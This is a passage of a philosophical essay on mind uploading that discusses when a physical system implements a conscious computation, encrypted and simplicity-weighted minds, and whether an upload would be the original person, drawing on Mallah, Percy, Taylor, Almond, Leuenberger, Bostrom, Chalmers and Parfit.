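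In a real gate, the exact output voltage may depend slightly on which input was low. Mallah suggests treating a continuous range of voltages as one value, so that small differences don't disqualify the gate. The scale still doesn't qualify, because the primes are scattered among the other numbers. But this also lets both readings of the gate with three voltage levels back in, because each groups neighbouring levels together. Mallah's criteria therefore exclude the walls and clocks, but a machine could still run two computations at once.

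Another of Stoica's claims raises the same worry about whether the computer or the person decoding its states does the computing. He proves that if a computer keeps its input in memory and has a clock, one can relabel its final state for one input as its final state for any other. He concludes that the computer computes the results for all the inputs at once. In his example, two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin fairly. His program checks only the division that gives everything to one friend, a difference of 60 cents. He then decodes this result into the results for all the other divisions, including the fair ones.

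For these coins, decoding means subtracting twice the value of every coin that moves to the other friend from the starting difference of 60 cents. If the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin move, the difference is 60 − 2 × 30, or zero, so the division is fair. The decoder needs the coins' values and has to do this calculation for each division. Stoica says that the program had already performed the other calculations in encrypted form, but it seems more accurate to say that the decoder performs them.

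### Parts that only replay

Not everyone accepts that states a machine never enters can matter to consciousness. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the sequence of states of any automaton running a given program. If that sequence is all that matters to consciousness, the problem of the conscious rock returns.

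As Mallah explains, Bishop supports his case by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced. This time, each new component produces a fixed series of outputs that happens to be right for the events about to occur. The remaining neurons get their usual signals, so the person notices nothing. If people can't lose experience without noticing, the person must still be conscious after every neuron has been replaced, even though the new components would not respond to anything unexpected.

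The reasoning that a silicon brain would be conscious therefore seems to imply that a recording would be conscious too. Mallah rejects this reasoning. He imagines removing neurons without replacing them, while something outside the brain supplies the signals they would have sent. The person never notices a change, but the last few neurons can't have the whole original experience. If people can lose experience without noticing, neither version of the replacement argument works.

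This keeps the requirement about unused states, but functionalists can no longer use the fading qualia argument. A defender of Chalmers might be able to keep both the requirement and the argument. Chalmers objects to such large mistakes about experience only in a mind that works normally, and a mind with replaying components doesn't work normally because it would fail at the first unexpected input.

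Mallah also discusses a monitor that would correct a computer if the computer departed from a set sequence, though it never does. Gidon and colleagues used their device for neurons to raise a similar problem. Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats its actions as a fixed series of inputs. This leaves a slightly different computation, which he presumes would be conscious if the original was.

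### Percy's three choices

Even a strict definition of implementation doesn't specify which part of the world to apply it to. Percy describes three choices someone has to make before saying which algorithm a physical system runs.

Someone has to draw a boundary around the system. Suppose a blind person types a question into a laptop, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and speaks it. One could draw the boundary around the laptop alone or around the laptop and the robot together. Physical influences cross the boundary in both cases.

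Someone also has to choose the inputs and outputs. Percy's example is a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers. Its first output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and its second is 1 if both are. Together the outputs give the sum, but the first alone gives XOR and the second alone gives AND. If one input is fixed at 1, the first output reverses the other input and the second repeats it.

Finally, someone has to decide what the symbols mean. The string 100 is four in binary and a hundred in decimal.

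People who use computers make these choices to suit themselves. Percy argues that consciousness can't depend on such choices, because an observer's point of view is part of what a theory of consciousness has to explain. If it did, one person could also make another conscious or unconscious by looking at them differently.

He thinks computational theories appeal to people because, on these theories, computation has a causal role, the material doesn't matter, and only a modest range of things are conscious. His trilemma is that any way of settling the choices puts at least one of these three benefits at risk.

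The boundary causes the most trouble. A theorist could fix it by a physical feature, such as the shape of an electromagnetic field, but then the material would matter after all. If every boundary is acceptable, the system made up of a person and a nearby river also contains the person's conscious algorithm, as do countless other systems, so consciousness is nearly everywhere. Integrated information theory avoids this with its exclusion rule, under which only the most integrated of any overlapping sets of parts is conscious. Percy objects that being the most integrated set has no effects beyond those of the parts, and that the theory already implies that some very simple things are dimly conscious.

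The other choices are easier to handle. Percy grants that a functionalist who cares only about causal structure can ignore what the symbols mean. Such a functionalist can also accept that the adding circuit computes XOR, AND and sums at once. The remaining worry is that ordinary objects might contain the algorithm for consciousness among their many possible inputs and outputs. Percy thinks this depends on how complicated the algorithm is. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface can form a vast number of patterns, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so the sand can't carry out long chains of steps. He wants computational theorists to specify their algorithms precisely enough to check whether trees or ponds run them. He also suggests that near-universal consciousness might be acceptable anyway.

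The trilemma is less of a problem for an upload than it seems. Mallah points out that the same object can be both round and rubber, and that neither description depends on who gives it. Similarly, an upload's machine must run the brain's computation, but it can run others too. The boundary problem also arises for living brains. A brain and the same brain minus one neuron both seem to have what consciousness requires, so a biological theorist also has to explain why there are not two people in one head.

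### One calculation on two messages

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, try to turn this kind of ambiguity into a contradiction. They use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Their version is too simple to keep anything secret, but it makes the mathematics easy to follow. To encrypt a bit x, which is 0 or 1, one chooses a prime number p as the key and a whole number q, and stores

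c = x + pq.

Dividing c by p leaves x as the remainder. With the keys 3 and 5, four stored numbers are enough to cover every pair of bits.

| Stored number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

One list of numbers can therefore contain two messages. The list 10, 16 decrypts to 1, 1 with key 3 and to 0, 1 with key 5. To apply AND, the computer multiplies the numbers and gets 160, which correctly decrypts to 1 with key 3 and 0 with key 5. NOT is 1 − c, and OR is 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂). These gates are enough to build any program, so a computer can run a program on both messages without using either key. In one example, a small circuit turns nine stored numbers into −1,223,600,000, which again decrypts to 1 with key 3 and 0 with key 5.

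Suppose that a program imitates a particular person perfectly. Its input could be a video of someone asking "What is your name?" or a video of a cat playing with yarn. The person would have an experience α during the first video and a very different experience β during the second. Wegloop and Vach encrypt each video with a different key, chosen so that both encrypted videos are the same list of numbers, B. An encrypted version of the program then runs on B. Decrypting the result with one key gives the person's reaction to the question, and decrypting it with the other gives their reaction to the cat.

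Wegloop and Vach assume that if a system gives the same outputs as a person for the same inputs, it has the same experience. Encrypting the question, running the program and decrypting the answer reproduces what the person would do, so the process should produce α. The same reasoning applied to the cat gives β. But the run between encryption and decryption is identical in both cases. If the experience depends only on that run, it must be both α and β, which are different.

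One could avoid the contradiction by saying that the experience also depends on how list B was produced. Wegloop and Vach reply that a random number generator might have produced the same list, so nobody would know which experience to expect. They conclude that one cannot rely on any simulation to have the experience of the person it imitates.

### Does the argument work against causal structure?

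The contradiction depends on the assumption that matching behaviour guarantees matching experience. A functionalist who thinks experience depends on internal causal structure can reject this assumption, because a lookup table could then match a person's behaviour without having any experience. Wegloop and Vach allow that there may be other reasons to connect an algorithm with an experience.

However, someone could rebuild the argument without this assumption. Suppose the original program copies the brain neuron by neuron, and the encrypted version replaces each of the program's gates with a piece of arithmetic. The remainders after dividing by one key then depend on one another as the program's bits would during the question, and the remainders after dividing by the other key as the bits would during the cat video. If remainders count as states of the machine's parts, a functionalist about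 causal structure also has to predict both α and β.

This is a contradiction only if a single run can produce just one experience, which seems wrong here. In the small example, changing a stored 10 to 16 changes the bit for key 5 but not the bit for key 3. The numbers contain two independent sets of bits, and the machine works on both. A functionalist can therefore predict two separate experiences, as they would if two computers had each run the program on one video.

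Wegloop and Vach consider a similar answer, that a computation produces every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. They object that a shaking box of sand would then have many experiences. With enough grains, one could pick some whose positions match the input now and others whose positions match the output later. (In their calculation, one keeps the same grains throughout and waits for the right moment.) But this mapping has the same flaw as Putnam's, which is that it fits only one input and one output. With a different input, the sand would almost certainly give the wrong answer, whereas the encrypted program gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

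Under Mallah's strict criteria, the encrypted program might not run the brain model at all. If the inputs are two of the four numbers in the table, a product of 150 can come only from 15 and 10. The product therefore shows that both bits were 0 with key 5, which the output bit 0 alone would not show. If the machine kept only the remainder after dividing by 15, this extra information would disappear, and the AND gate would meet the criteria for both messages. A functionalist who accepted these criteria might consistently predict neither experience from the machine that keeps the full product and both from the machine that keeps only the remainder.

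This kind of ambiguity is also very unlikely to arise by accident. If someone encrypts bits with key 3 and chooses each q at random, a stored number has a two-in-five chance of leaving a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. The chance that a thousand numbers all do so is about 1 in 10³⁹⁸, and even then the resulting bits would probably be meaningless. The makers of an upload can avoid the problem by not deliberately packing a second message into the data.

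### A mind whose key is lost

Jessica Taylor (jessicata), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), develops a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. She assumes that a digital brain emulation can be conscious and imagines running one under secure homomorphic encryption, with the key beside the computer. Anyone with the key can read the results, which might include an essay the emulation has written about consciousness. Taylor thinks it would be strange if encryption removed the emulation's experience, because encryption works like a virtual machine, an extra layer of software between the program and the hardware.

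Next, someone moves the key away, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. It is hard to believe that any of these steps ends the experience. Finally, someone destroys the key. This does not change what the computer is doing, so Taylor concludes that the encrypted mind is probably still conscious.

A functionalist could object at the start that the encrypted program lacks the right causal structure. Someone who accepts the whole series gets the odd result that the mind knows what it is experiencing, but an outsider who knew every physical detail of the computer could not work this out in any practical amount of time. Taylor sees three possibilities. Even a complete account of reality might not let anyone work out the mind's contents efficiently, reality might have more computing power than physics does, or reality might contain information that physics leaves out.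 She favours the last two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

A commenter on Taylor's essay compares the encrypted mind with a rainbow. The physical state of the air and light determines how the rainbow looks to an observer, even if calculating its appearance is impractical. Taylor replies that it isn't clear the rainbow is so hard to calculate, and that a hard computation must happen somewhere if it produces experience. But the computation that produces the encrypted mind happens inside the computer. Finding the key is hard, but the mind doesn't depend on anyone finding it. Similarly, a large number has definite prime factors even if nobody can work them out. The puzzle is therefore about what outsiders can know, and it gives little reason to reject physicalism.

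It does, however, separate interpretations that are hard to find from those that are hard to use. Taylor mentions a proposal by the philosopher Jeff Buechner to allow only computationally realistic interpretations. To read WordStar into a wall, someone would have to work out what WordStar does and then search for molecules to match, so the interpreter would do the computing. The key to the encrypted mind may be almost impossible to find but easy to use once found. A rule against interpretations that are hard to find would therefore exclude both the wall and the mind, but a rule against those that are hard to use would exclude only the wall. Someone who prefers simple interpretations would look instead at how long the key is.

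## Weighting models by their simplicity

The key to an encrypted mind may be only a few hundred bits long, while an interpretation that reads a word processor into a wall would have to be about as long as the word processor. One could give each interpretation a weight that shrinks as its length grows, rather than accepting the first and rejecting the second. Several writers have proposed such weights for interpretations, models or minds. These weights would also supply a measure on an infinite set of models, which equal weights cannot do.

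### Description length and the universal prior

The description length K of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer. A million repetitions of "01" have a short description, because a simple loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Running time doesn't count, so a program can be short even if it takes longer than the age of the universe to run.

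Now suppose someone feeds the computer random bits by flipping a coin. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. An object's universal prior is the chance that the computer produces it this way, using any program. *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) cites a theorem by Leonid Levin that lets us estimate this chance as 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit in an object's shortest description therefore halves its weight.

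These weights add up to at most 1, even when there are infinitely many programs, as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one. For example, if the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the programs are listed. Padding also loses most of its effect. If every idle line adds ten bits, all the padded versions of a program together have about a thousandth of the original's weight.

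Weighting models by their simplicity gives "most models" a definite meaning, but the result may not be relevant to uploads. Suppose a crude model of a brain omits a detail that takes ten bits to specify. There are 1,024 models that include the detail, one for each setting of the bits, and each has about 1/1,024 of the crude model's weight, so together they have about the same weight as the crude model. If consciousness requires the detail and only one setting works, conscious models have about 1/2,000 of the total weight. If every setting works, they have about half. So we still need to know how exact a model must be to be conscious. The weighting also favours models that are easy to specify, whereas the makers of an upload would deliberately collect enormous amounts of data about one brain.

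### The choice of reference computer

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. However, any general-purpose computer can run another's programs after reading a translator, so description lengths on the two computers differ by at most the length of the longer translator. The choice of computer therefore changes the weights by no more than a constant factor, which is why *Summary of UDASSA* calls the prior universal.

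The constant can be huge, because a 300-bit translator allows the weights to differ by a factor of up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Suppose that a conscious model takes 910 bits on one computer and an unconscious model takes 900, so the unconscious model has 1,024 times the weight. A different computer might have a built-in instruction for updating a neuron, which shortens the conscious model to 880 bits and leaves the other at 900. The conscious model would then have about a million times the weight, even though neither model has changed.

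Paul Almond, an independent writer and former programmer, tried to find a reference language with no bias towards particular uses. He proposed comparing two languages directly, without relying on a third language, hardware or physics. A commenter on *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009) objected that this would only exchange one bias for another. There is also no general way to calculate the length of the shortest description, because that would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop with the right output. Writing a description proves that one of that length exists, but it is usually impossible to prove that there is no shorter one.

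### Minds that are hard to find

Almond applied the idea to the problem of Searle's wall. Finding a mind in a physical process requires a detector, a program that turns a description of the process into the mind's computation. Almond accepts that a complicated enough detector can find any mind in almost anything. But he gives each mind a measure, the proportion of all possible detectors that would find something like it. If a short detector works, so do many others, and the measure is high. On this view, a mind in a wall exists, but its measure is close to zero.

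In a LessWrong post, steven0461 recommended Almond's essays, and Almond answered readers' objections. A commenter, SilasBarta, argued that the wall doesn't run the program because the interpretation must keep growing to match the wall's random movements, whereas a computer's screen and keyboard keep working the same way. Almond replied that someone might care only about a ten-second computation, for which a fixed interpretation would be enough, however complicated.

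SilasBarta also suggested that a detector longer than the program it supposedly finds has found nothing. Almond asked whether a mind of 10²¹ bits could be conscious if a detector of 10²¹ bits finds it, but cease to exist if the detector needs one more bit. SilasBarta compared the wall to a computer sold on condition that the buyer check every answer by hand. Almond agreed that he would want his money back, but said he would also want it back if he had to do almost all of the work, so the example doesn't justify drawing the line at equal length.

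Almond's main thought experiment is a mind that gradually encrypts itself, becoming a little harder to find at each step. No single step seems to make the mind disappear. He then imagines two simulations of the same person, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue ball. If the simulation with the blue ball becomes slightly harder to find, the person should still regard both as possible. Almond thinks the chance of seeing blue should fall smoothly as the encryption deepens. He stresses that the mind would not feel its lower measure, which affects only which situation the person should expect to be in.

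Another commenter, loqi, asked who is supposed to find the mind. If a mind encrypts itself and gives the key to a few friends, it would be strange for its existence to depend on whether a particular observer has the key. Almond's definition avoids this because it counts all possible detectors, whether or not anyone has them. It also implies that destroying the key to Taylor's encrypted mind would hardly change the mind's measure. Because running time doesn't count, a short detector could try every possible key and stop when the result looks like a mind, although in practice nobody could find the mind.

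Almond's examples are a good argument against a sharp boundary at equal length, but they don't show that length is what matters. Mallah's rules for implementation exclude the wall, however short the detector is, because the wall's parts don't affect one another in the right way. Someone who accepts those rules need not give the wall's mind even a tiny measure. Almond's weights are useful mainly to someone who already believes that every interpretation counts for something.

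### Tomasik's weighted interpretations

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has a similar proposal but a different view of consciousness. He thinks there is only physics, and that we attribute consciousness to some physical systems much as we call some objects tables. His weights determine how much moral importance to attach to each interpretation of a system. Let p be the system, i an interpretation and c(p, i) the computation that p performs under i. If V is the moral value of a computation and w the weight of an interpretation, then

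value of p = Σ w(p, i) · V(c(p, i)),

where the sum covers every interpretation and the weights add up to 1. One option is to make w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the description length of the interpretation. Suppose a machine has just two interpretations. Under one, which takes 100 bits, it is suffering, with a value of −8. Under the other, which takes 103 bits, it is happy, with a value of +8. The weights are 8/9 and 1/9, so the machine's value is about −6.2.

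Tomasik points out that the simplest interpretations describe trivial computations, which is a serious difficulty for this weighting. One can read almost any object as a machine with two states by calling everything before noon A and everything after noon B. If this takes 1,000 fewer bits than reading the object as a brain, the trivial reading gets about 10³⁰¹ times as much weight. Trivial computations must then either have almost no value or matter more than people do, and Tomasik takes both possibilities seriously.

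He also considers weighting interpretations by both their simplicity and how well they predict the system's physical behaviour, as scientists do with theories. This favours richer computations than simplicity alone, which selects far too coarse a grain. But with enough data, the combined weighting would probably select the finest grain, the laws of physics, and not anything that resembles a mind.

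Tomasik therefore allows other factors to affect the weight, such as whether the system reliably follows the computation and would have followed it with different inputs. A good interpretation also helps an observer make predictions. Someone who knows that a dog's brain is signalling thirst can predict that the dog will walk to its bowl, but someone who reads thirst into the molecules of a wall learns nothing about how they will move. These additions make the weights more sensible, but they also take over much of the role that simplicity was supposed to have in setting them.

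### UDASSA

A more ambitious proposal, UDASSA, applies the universal prior to experience itself. The name combines "universal distribution" (another name for the universal prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution gives a weight to every pattern of information, including moments of experience. The self-selection assumption treats your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, in proportion to their weights. According to a wiki page, *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the view on the everything-list mailing list, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. Hal Finney described it in a post to the list, *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005), and the longer *Summary of UDASSA* gives the details.

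*Summary of UDASSA* suggests that the shortest programs for a human moment of experience have two parts. One part generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other selects one observer. Such a program should be shorter than one that contains all the details of the experience, because simple laws might generate a whole universe.

The selector creates odd differences between people. A commenter on *Physics-based anthropics?* suggests a program that scans the universe for lasting, orderly objects with many structured electrical discharges inside them, lists them and picks the nth. Describing observer n then takes about K(n) bits. For a typical number below a million, this is around 20 bits plus overhead, but 524,288 is 2¹⁹ and has a much shorter description. Another commenter observes that people with special numbers get extra weight, apparently for no reason. The philosopher Joe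 Carlsmith considers this a serious problem, because the favoured people are no more real than the others and their brains need not differ.

The selector also affects whether extra copies of a mind add weight. *Summary of UDASSA* holds that each additional copy of a pattern gives it more weight. That is right if the selector specifies a place and time, because each copy is then about as hard to specify as a single copy would be. But if the selector lists all the copies of one mind and picks one, picking from a million copies takes about 20 extra bits, so their total weight is about the same as that of a single copy. Nobody knows which kind of selector is shortest.

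Christiano imagines splitting a computer two atoms thick, which is running a simulated person, into two working computers, each one atom thick. He argues that the thick computer already counts double, because there are two equally long descriptions of where to find the computation, one for each layer, so the split changes nothing of moral importance. But Dai asked whether a simulated person on the thick computer should be indifferent between moving to a thin one and flipping a coin that might end the simulation, since each option halves the person's weight. The person wouldn't notice the move, so treating it as equal to a 50 per cent risk of death is hard to accept. A commenter suggested a selector that finds the computer once and then tracks it as a single object, in which case its thickness would make little difference.

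Finney had doubts about the universal distribution too. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) discussed Dai's example of a device that solves the halting problem, which no computer can do. The distribution gives such a device a probability of zero, although it seems wrong to be certain that none exists. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) worried that if people built the view into an AI, no evidence could convince it that something non-computable existed. By then he considered the view flawed but a useful step towards a more general account of rationality.

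### Leuenberger's simulated room

Leuenberger uses the universal prior to argue that an upload on an ordinary computer would be far less conscious than the original brain. He imagines a philosopher who lets a scientist scan his brain and simulate it, along with his body and room, on a supercomputer. The original and the copy talk by video until both admit that they don't know which of them is the original.

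The room has a red door and a blue door. The original will receive a large reward if he leaves by the red door and stay poor if he leaves by the blue one. The copy will suffer a torturous death behind the red door, but behind the blue door the scientist will end the simulation painlessly. The philosopher can't tell from anything in the room whether he is the original or the copy.

Leuenberger's solution is to compare the lengths of two programs. Let Q be the mathematical structure of the philosopher's experience, insofar as mathematics can describe it. Assuming that simple rules generate the whole history of the universe, he expects the shortest program for Q to have four components:

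1. The program computes every physical event in the history of the universe.
2. It searches this history for the place and time of the philosopher's mind.
3. It turns the detailed physical events there into a description, μ, of the computations the mind performs, probably at the level of neurons.
4. It calculates Q from μ.

Component 1 is the same for the original and the copy, because both are in the same universe. Component 4 is nearly the same, because their minds work alike. Component 2 may differ, but Leuenberger expects the difference to be small. Part of component 2 specifies one mind out of many, and the number of bits this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds.

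The difference comes from component 3, which needs more bits for the computer than for the brain. In both cases, the program must first recognise moving electric charges. Leuenberger thinks that in a brain, this is already close to a description of the neurons' activity. In the computer, layers of software lie between the currents and the simulated neurons, so the program must also interpret binary currents as numbers and work out which numbers represent each simulated neuron's shape, position and voltage.

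If the program for the copy is δ bits longer, the odds in favour of being the original are 2^δ to 1. With δ = 20, they are 1,048,576 to 1. Software is usually far more complex than 20 bits, so Leuenberger concludes that the philosopher should confidently leave by the red door. He says the choice would be harder if the copy ran on neuromorphic hardware without complicated software.

The better choice of door depends heavily on the exact number of bits. Suppose the torture is 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, and the blue door has a value of zero. With a difference of 20 bits, the risk of torture is about 1 in 1,000,000 and the red door is the better choice. With 10 bits, the risk is about 1 in 1,000 and the red door is a terrible choice.

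The simulation may not need more bits, though, because component 3 has to read the simulated neurons, not reproduce the software that runs them. If the voltages are stored in order, one short rule can locate all of them, although the program may need more rules to follow data that moves around in memory. Reading a real brain is also complicated, because charges move in muscles, in glia and in the fluid between cells too, so the program must specify what a neuron is and which movements count as a spike. Leuenberger admits that accurate estimates are impossible at present. But if even the sign of δ is uncertain, we can't infer from the argument which of the two is more likely to be the original.

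### From odds to amounts of experience

Leuenberger then interprets these odds as amounts of consciousness. If there are a thousand people at place A and ten at place B, someone who doesn't know where they are should think A a hundred times more likely, and there is also a hundred times as much consciousness at A. He infers that the probability of being a certain mind rises with the expected quantity of its consciousness. He prefers this reading to one in which the result is the chance that the mind is conscious at all, because he wants to avoid the possibility of a person who believes they are conscious but is completely unconscious.

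This conclusion doesn't follow. In the example of the two places, everyone counts equally, so more people means both better odds and more experience, but odds can differ for other reasons. Suppose a sleeping woman wakes in room A if a die shows one to five, and in room B if it shows six. On waking, she should think A five times more likely, but she would be just as conscious in room B. If description length determined the amount of experience, the observer whose number is 2¹⁹ would also be far more conscious than her neighbours, merely because her place on a list is shorter to describe.

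The simulated room has the same problem. The copy reasons as the original does, becomes just as confident that it is the original, and also goes through the red door. If the copy's suffering is as real as a person's, following Leuenberger's advice leads to a torturous death every time someone runs the experiment. The advice is harmless only if the copy's experience is about a million times smaller, and that doesn't follow from the odds alone.

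On Leuenberger's view, if a computer's weight is very low, a person has little reason to exchange their biological life for life as an upload, and one wouldn't have to worry about exploiting virtual minds. A mistake about the weight could therefore have terrible consequences. His preferred reading doesn't fully avoid the unconscious believer either, since he accepts that a mind with an extremely low weight could function normally while being effectively unconscious.

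### Duplicated brains and fractional minds

In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom also argues that two minds can have the same kind of experience in different amounts, but he relates the amount to how the machine works. He first asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so suffering would be no reason not to do it. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nothing anyone does could add any pain. Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers wrongly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin instead of 2.7. Mistaken observers are rare, but if identical experiences count only once, the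 number of experiences no longer reflects their rarity. Bostrom therefore accepts Duplication.

To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise while it runs a conscious program. An imaginary plane through each wire changes nothing. Next, someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane, and finally moves the halves apart. He thinks the duplication happens when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond separately to different inputs. Under Christiano's weights, by contrast, the thick computer counts double even before the split.

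Duplication can be partial. If someone duplicates and insulates only single logic gates, no second mind appears, because one gate does far too little. As the insulated sections grow, one may become large enough to support an experience by itself, and part of the stream of experience then exists twice.

Unreliable parts produce a different kind of partial existence. Suppose each gate gives the right output with a probability of 99 per cent. A run with 1,000 gate operations then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no errors. If the gates gradually became less reliable, until their outputs were random, it would be arbitrary to pick one exact level of reliability at which experience disappears. Bostrom suggests that an error-free run might instead produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. There would be less of the same experience, just as two copies would have more of it, but pains would not feel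 duller and colours would not look faded.

Bostrom distinguishes this from a machine whose gates are reliable except when a separate random device switches them off. If the device never switches them off during a run, the computation happens normally. If it does, and random outputs happen to be right, the machine has only imitated the computation. Bostrom also considers that in borderline cases there may be no definite answer about whether the computation occurs. He thinks fractions of a mind could still be a useful way to make the concept more precise.

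Bostrom assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so his argument won't persuade someone who thinks experience requires living tissue. For those who share the assumption, the argument gives no reason to expect less experience from a brain model just because it runs under several layers of software. Unreliable computation would reduce the amount of experience, but ordinary processors make very few errors.

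## Whether the conscious copy would be the original person

Even if an upload uses the right model and is as conscious as the person it came from, it could still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same functional organization, so on Chalmers's view it has the same kind of experience. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. A brain's organization may therefore determine what an experience is like but not who has it.

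Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is exact similarity, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two new copies of a book are qualitatively but not numerically identical. Someone thinking about uploading usually wants to know whether the upload will be numerically the same person as them.

### Ways to upload a person

The answer may depend on the procedure. In destructive uploading, technicians preserve a brain, slice it, scan the slices and build a model from the scans, so only the upload remains. In non-destructive uploading, they scan the brain without harming it, so the original person and the upload both exist. Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could scan a brain harmlessly in enough detail. In gradual uploading, devices take over from the neurons a few at a time, as in the replacement argument for consciousness, until a computer does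 everything the neurons did.

Biological theories of identity hold that a person survives only if their brain or body survives. Psychological theories require mental continuity, in which a person's earlier memories, plans and traits give rise to the later ones. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one.

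The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, with both halves working well. The two resulting people cannot both be the original, because they would then be the same person as each other. There is also no reason to choose one over the other, so strictly speaking neither is the original. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that the patient had lived, and it seems odd that the patient should count as dead because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation of psychological continuity, which he called R, and that a person can have this relation to two later people at once.

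Piccinini objects that this operation is physiologically impossible, because the lower parts of the brain do not divide the way the two hemispheres do, and half a brain cannot control a whole body. Uploads avoid this difficulty because the same program can run on two computers.

| Account | Destructive | Non-destructive | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person dies | The person is the one with the living brain | The person dies at some stage, perhaps with no exact moment |
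| Psychological | The person survives | Both have a claim, so the theory needs a rule for branching | The person survives |
| Closest continuer | The person survives as the upload | The person is the one with the living brain | The person survives |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues |

All the entries except those for the biological view assume that the upload is conscious and closely resembles the original person.

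### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers gives an argument for pessimism about destructive uploading and another for optimism. The pessimistic argument starts with a man called Dave, whose brain remains intact when technicians upload him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is only a copy. The argument then runs as follows:

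1. DigiDave is not Dave if the original brain survives.
2. If so, DigiDave is not Dave if the procedure destroys the brain either.
3. Therefore Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

A closest-continuer theorist rejects line 2, because DigiDave is the closest continuer once BioDave is gone. Many people find it unacceptable that, on this view, whether Dave exists would depend on what technicians did to a brain in another room, even though nothing about DigiDave had changed.

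Someone who rejects line 1 has to explain how BioDave and DigiDave could both be Dave when they already have different thoughts. Chalmers thinks an optimist should treat the case as Parfit treats the divided brain, and say that Dave survives as both without being identical to either, though this doesn't settle which of them would own Dave's house.

In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months. Any one of these replacements seems unlikely to turn Dave into someone else. If he is the same person after each month as before it, the fully silicon person at the end is Dave. A pessimist might say that one replacement kills him, but the surgeons could divide that step into smaller ones until each involved a single neuron, and people lose neurons every day without dying. The pessimist might say instead that Dave dies gradually, but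 then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be gradually killing everyone.

Dave can also stay conscious throughout, and Chalmers considers this unbroken stream of experience a very strong reason to say that he survives. The surgeons could then do the work in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, it is hard to see why he would not survive instant destructive uploading, in which the replacement happens all at once.

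According to Chalmers, the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry the person from the brain to the computer, and instant uploading has no such stages. A ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time seems to remain the same ship, but a replica built from scratch does not. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having his brain destroyed. He would be happy to upload gradually.

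Even gradual uploading raises a problem if the surgeons keep every neuron they remove and reassemble the original brain in another body. The optimistic argument implies that the silicon person is Dave. But the reassembled brain consists of Dave's own neurons, connected as before, and most people would call the person with that brain Dave if the silicon person didn't exist. Parfit's view handles this case better than the other views because it doesn't require a choice between the two people.

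Piccinini rejects uploading altogether. He says it requires that human brains can be simulated realistically, that the simulations would have conscious minds like the originals, and that the original minds would survive the process. He finds the first two requirements implausible and denies the third. That denial is the boldest of the three claims, because it would apply even to a perfect model. DigiDave gives it some support if survival means strict identity. Someone who accepts Parfit's view could agree with Piccinini that the upload is not the original person and still not think that uploading is like death.

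### Surgery that stops the brain

Some people doubt that they could survive destructive uploading because it interrupts the brain's activity. Hayworth (2010) points out in *Killed by bad philosophy* that surgeons already interrupt this activity when they operate on certain aneurysms deep in the brain. They cool the patient to about 10 degrees Celsius and stop the heart for up to an hour. By his account, all communication between neurons stops during that time, yet hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives.

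Hayworth infers that the brain's structure, rather than its continuous activity, preserves the person. In principle, technicians could record that structure by fixing the brain's proteins and fats in place with chemicals, replacing its water with plastic resin and scanning it at a resolution of five nanometres. The upload would then start from a state like that of a patient waking after the cooling operation.

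The surgery is good evidence that people can survive a complete pause in brain activity, but it doesn't show that a copy of the brain's structure would be enough for survival. The same brain is there before and after the operation, and a biological theorist expects the patient to survive for that reason.

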